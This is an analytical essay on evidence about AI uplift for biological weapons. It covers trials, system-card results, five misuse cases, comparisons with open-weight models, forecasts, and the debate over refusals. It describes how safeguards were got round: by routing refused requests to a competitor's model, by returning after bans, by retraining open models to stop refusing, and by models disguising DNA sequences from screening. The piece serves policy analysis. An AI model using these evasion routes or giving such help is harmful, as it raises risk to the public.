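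Some of Active Site's results also support the sceptics. Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

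Jia and colleagues seem right that the single label covers two barriers, one much harder to overcome than the other. Fewer than half of the unaided novices failed at simple techniques, but nearly all failed to put a long procedure together. A model's value to an attacker then depends mostly on whether it can supply the expert judgement that novices lack.

### Trials with experts in 2026

Anthropic's trials come closer to this question, although they again assessed written work. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported giving doctoral-level biologists with no experience of weapons or defence work 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult but already published virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

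| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With refusal-free Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people with only the internet. Its best protocol still had two critical failures, and Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8 on average. The results from the two Opus groups are a reason for caution about small samples. People with the newer Opus model made more critical failures than people with the older one, though they also had only three days, rather than four, to use their 16 hours.

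Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone, as an agent with extra tools. Five such runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who worked with the model. On this task, at least, biologists with doctorates added little to what the model could do without them. If that holds more widely, people without training in biology could also produce such a document. A document with four critical failures is still not a working protocol, and Anthropic stressed that even experts would find a perfect one hard to carry out.

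The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked each pair to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours.

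Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest single signal that the model might help experts create new kinds of weapon. But no team worked without the model, so we can't tell from the exercise how large that advantage would have been. If specialists and generalists were equally good to begin with, generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

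In a separate exercise, five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to write plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. Self-reports of uplift are weak evidence. Active Site's participants, for example, came to think less of the models as they used them.

Outside reviewers have reached similar judgements by less formal methods. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, staff biologists who questioned OpenAI's model found that it gave "meaningful expert uplift", though it still needed human input. They judged the model against their own expertise, without a control group. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

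The main difficulty with larger trials is that new models come out before the trials finish. Four new frontier models were released while Active Site's trial was running. METR proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. Cost is less of an obstacle, since Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks. METR also points out that safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show danger may have no safeguards ready when it does.

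## What safeguards withhold and what attackers can get elsewhere

A safeguard protects nobody if the model gives the dangerous help anyway, or if it refuses and the attacker gets the same help from another source. Most of the trials since 2025 provide little evidence about either possibility, because researchers switched safeguards off. The main exception is Zhang and colleagues' study, a joint project of the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, in which novices had access to a range of commercial models.

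### Novices with commercial models

The study had 57 participants. Ten came from fields such as English, film and psychology, and alternated between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task under one of these conditions. The tasks came from eight sets of written and computer problems, and the longest took up to 13 hours.

The study's 4.16-fold gain is an odds ratio. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models. Expert biologists without models scored 31.0%, though they had at most 30 minutes per question.

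It is less clear how much the safeguards hindered participants. Scale AI wrote that nearly 90% of participants indicated "no meaningful barriers", but the study's list of follow-up questions did not mention safeguards. After each task, participants wrote free-form notes in response to prompts, such as when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating. A language model then searched the notes for signs of trouble with safeguards and found none in 89.6% of cases. This kind of coding seems unreliable, because it also found mentions of a model refusing in the notes of 24.7% of the group with models and 22.1% of the internet-only group, who had no model to refuse them. The percentages fit a total of 77 rather than 57, so some people were probably counted more than once.

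The safeguards were also mostly older ones. Participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4, the first Anthropic model with the stricter ASL-3 protections, came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. Participants reached the models through Scale AI's tool, so protections that depend on monitoring individual accounts probably had little effect.

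The test questions limit the conclusion further. The virology set leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and other sets cover ordinary laboratory biology. A company may want its model to answer such questions, so the answers don't show that a safeguard failed. One set, a long virus-design exercise, was closer to the requests companies try to block. When the researchers gave it to four models working alone, two refused most or all of it. It was also the only set on which people with models did no better than people without (53.4% against 58.2%). Refusals may have contributed, but Zhang and colleagues had also given every participant the key scientific paper, which they suggest as another cause.

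They also argue that refusals work less well than plausible wrong answers, because a refusal tells the user to look elsewhere. This is conjecture, since no group in the study received deliberately wrong answers. Such answers would also harm the many honest scientists who received them.

### Five cases among Claude's users

Users can circumvent safeguards, and a determined user has more time to try than a trial participant. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude got access anyway and used it for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

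| Work | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests |
| Plans for experiments on bird flu in mammals | Confined the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Let Claude Opus 5 draft all of it in about an hour |
| Toxin research (two cases) | Let most of the work through |

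The chikungunya case is the clearest example of one model substituting for another. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developers worried that Claude's refusals would drive customers away, so they arranged for a competitor's model to take the requests Claude would reject. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

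After Claude refused, people took their requests to another model. Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) points out that Anthropic did not say which model it was or whether it answered. The value of Claude's refusal is therefore unknown.

Gounder also quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who warned against reading the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. The pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and military institutes do defensive research too. A scientist might hide their location to keep the work secret, or just to get the best tools available. If the work was legitimate, the refusals hindered it without preventing an attack.

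The bird flu case is better evidence that a safeguard can withhold help. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and far less than its stronger models could have given. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the estimate is plausible for models that weak.

In the toxin cases, the classifier let the work through by design. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, but these users were trained scientists working on new compounds with medical uses. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't determine a user's purpose from technical questions like these, and that the company would have to check who its users are.

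### Measuring risk against an open model

A rival company can at least tighten its safeguards, but open-weight models set a lasting minimum for what an attacker can get.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) judges risk against that minimum. Reflection rates the biological risk of Beam, an open-weight model, as "Limited", meaning it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Part of the evidence is a trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3.

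| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's points. Without that person, the group's average would be about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes only that neither model materially helps novices.

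Even this is a little too strong. The trial had no internet-only group, so it did not measure uplift. Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero with a model, which rules out any gain from it for them. But an attack needs only one success, so the person who scored 56 matters more than the median. A result of one in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

It's also unclear whether Beam knew less than Kimi K3 or refused more. Beam turned down 64.6% of high-risk biology requests on SecureBio's test of refusals, while ten of the 13 open models that Reflection compared, including Kimi K3, turned down 35.9% or less. Beam scored highest on knowledge of human pathogens, with 61% to Kimi K3's 60%. If refusals explain Beam's low scores in the trial, the gap with Kimi K3 could disappear once someone retrains Beam to stop refusing. Adding knowledge that a model never learned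 is harder, but the filtering that Reflection describes removed mainly personal data and explicit content. Reflection plans filters for specific harms in future models.

Reflection's reasoning is sound for a single release. If Kimi K3 is already public, a similar model gives attackers little that they lack. But if every developer reasons this way, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release is acceptable if it raises an attacker's chance of success by less than half a percentage point over the best open model. Ten releases that each add 0.4 points would all pass, but together they would raise the chance from 1% to 5%. Using a baseline fixed at some past date would show the total increase, but it would also hold the tenth developer responsible for the risk added by the other nine.

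Safeguards on a closed model are valuable only to the extent that the model is more capable than the best open one. By late 2026, all 13 open models in Reflection's comparison had beaten the expert score on the human pathogen test, with results from 48.3% to 61%. The closed models in Zhang and colleagues' study, from the first half of 2025, had averaged 41.1% on an earlier version of the test.

Open models still trailed the leading ones, at least in other fields. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on tests of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. In biology, Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities not available anywhere else. If so, its safeguards withhold those capabilities from attackers until open models catch up. CBS News' *Open-weight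 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

### What forecasters think safeguards buy

No trial can measure how many epidemics a safeguard prevents, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

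| Scenario | Experts' median estimate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI adds. That prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year (0.85% of 100,000), so even a small reduction in risk can justify considerable costs.

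But the lower risk estimate can't be attributed to refusals alone. The last scenario combines protections against jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards, with a legal duty on companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. It also requires frontier models to have closed weights, so the forecasters were assuming that attackers couldn't turn to a frontier open-weight model. Now that Kimi K3 exists, the same protections would presumably reduce the risk by less.

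The estimates are also shaky. The experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most expected only after 2030. The institute found that o3 could already do this in April 2025. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that a panel of 77 surveyed later that year again gave a median of 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The panels differed, but people seem to expect a milestone to matter more before a model reaches it than afterwards. The middle half of the later panel's estimates spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

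Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again after Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant uplift. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also said what they would estimate if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, and the median was 0.7%. So these forecasters treat laboratory trials as relevant to the risk, but even a fivefold uplift would only about double their original estimate.

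### The price of a broad filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the older Opus 5 answered it instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic expected the blocking to frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

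In August Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. So most of what the original filter caught was material that Anthropic later allowed, such as questions about lab results and symptoms. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said this meant Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic plans to give verified researchers separate access.

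The filter denies an attacker the difference in capability between Fable 5 and Opus 5. That difference may be large for the hardest problems, but Opus 5 drafted the poxvirus grant application in an hour.

### The dispute over what refusals are worth

A broader version of the sceptics' view from 2024 is that the outcome depends on laboratory work and open models, which a closed model's refusals cannot affect. Reflection relies on both points in its verdict on Beam, citing real-world barriers outside the model and the wide availability of comparable systems. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also finds the studies of AI and biological risk "nascent, often speculative" or limited in their methods.

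The two points are in tension. If laboratory work stops nearly everyone, open and closed models are both fairly harmless. Open models can be dangerous only if advice matters, and in that case a closed model that gives better advice is even more dangerous.

Defenders of safeguards reply that a barrier can be useful without being complete. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he believes in layering several imperfect defences. Safeguards can also help companies detect misuse. A blocked request led Anthropic to investigate the chikungunya platform, ban its accounts and alert the authorities. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer would not be detected this way, and the platform operator's quick return suggests that bans delay attackers by days rather than years. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for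 Health Security, praised Anthropic's efforts but stressed that they were voluntary and that no US policy required developers to test for such risks.

People also disagree about whom the safeguards should stop. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers, who need less help, than about novices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears instead that AI will give expertise to many malicious but otherwise average people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University notes that people with the skill to attack don't necessarily want to, and the United States trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in biology and biomedicine, yet there have been hardly any attacks.

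Amodei's concern about novices is the stronger one if we count only how many people might attempt an attack. To use invented figures, if one person in a million wants to cause mass death, 100 million ordinary adults include 100 such people and 100,000 experts include an average of 0.1. Experts then pose the greater threat only if their chance of success is more than a thousand times a novice's. That may well be true if a novice's chance is close to zero, which is why the laboratory trials matter to this dispute. The answer also affects which safeguards make sense. Refusing questions about known weapons has little downside and mostly hinders novices. Hindering experts requires blocking questions that working scientists ask every day, or checking who is asking.

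David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, thinks the focus on AI is a mistake. He told Transformer that most of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI, and Batalis agreed that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would bring the most benefit for the effort. They have a good case, because screening DNA orders works whichever model an attacker used, including an open one. As of February 2026, US law did not require this screening. Manheim still sees a role for AI developers, and would have them leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of training data altogether.

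Model safeguards are still useful alongside controls on materials, because models may help people get round those controls. In one of SecureBio's tests, models have to disguise a dangerous DNA sequence from screening software in a way that someone could later reverse. Kimi K3 did best in Reflection's comparison, with an average score of 46.2%. A panel of language models graded the answers and nobody ordered any DNA, so this is weak evidence about real orders. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends both universal screening of DNA orders longer than 50 units and licensed auditors to enforce safeguards on frontier models.
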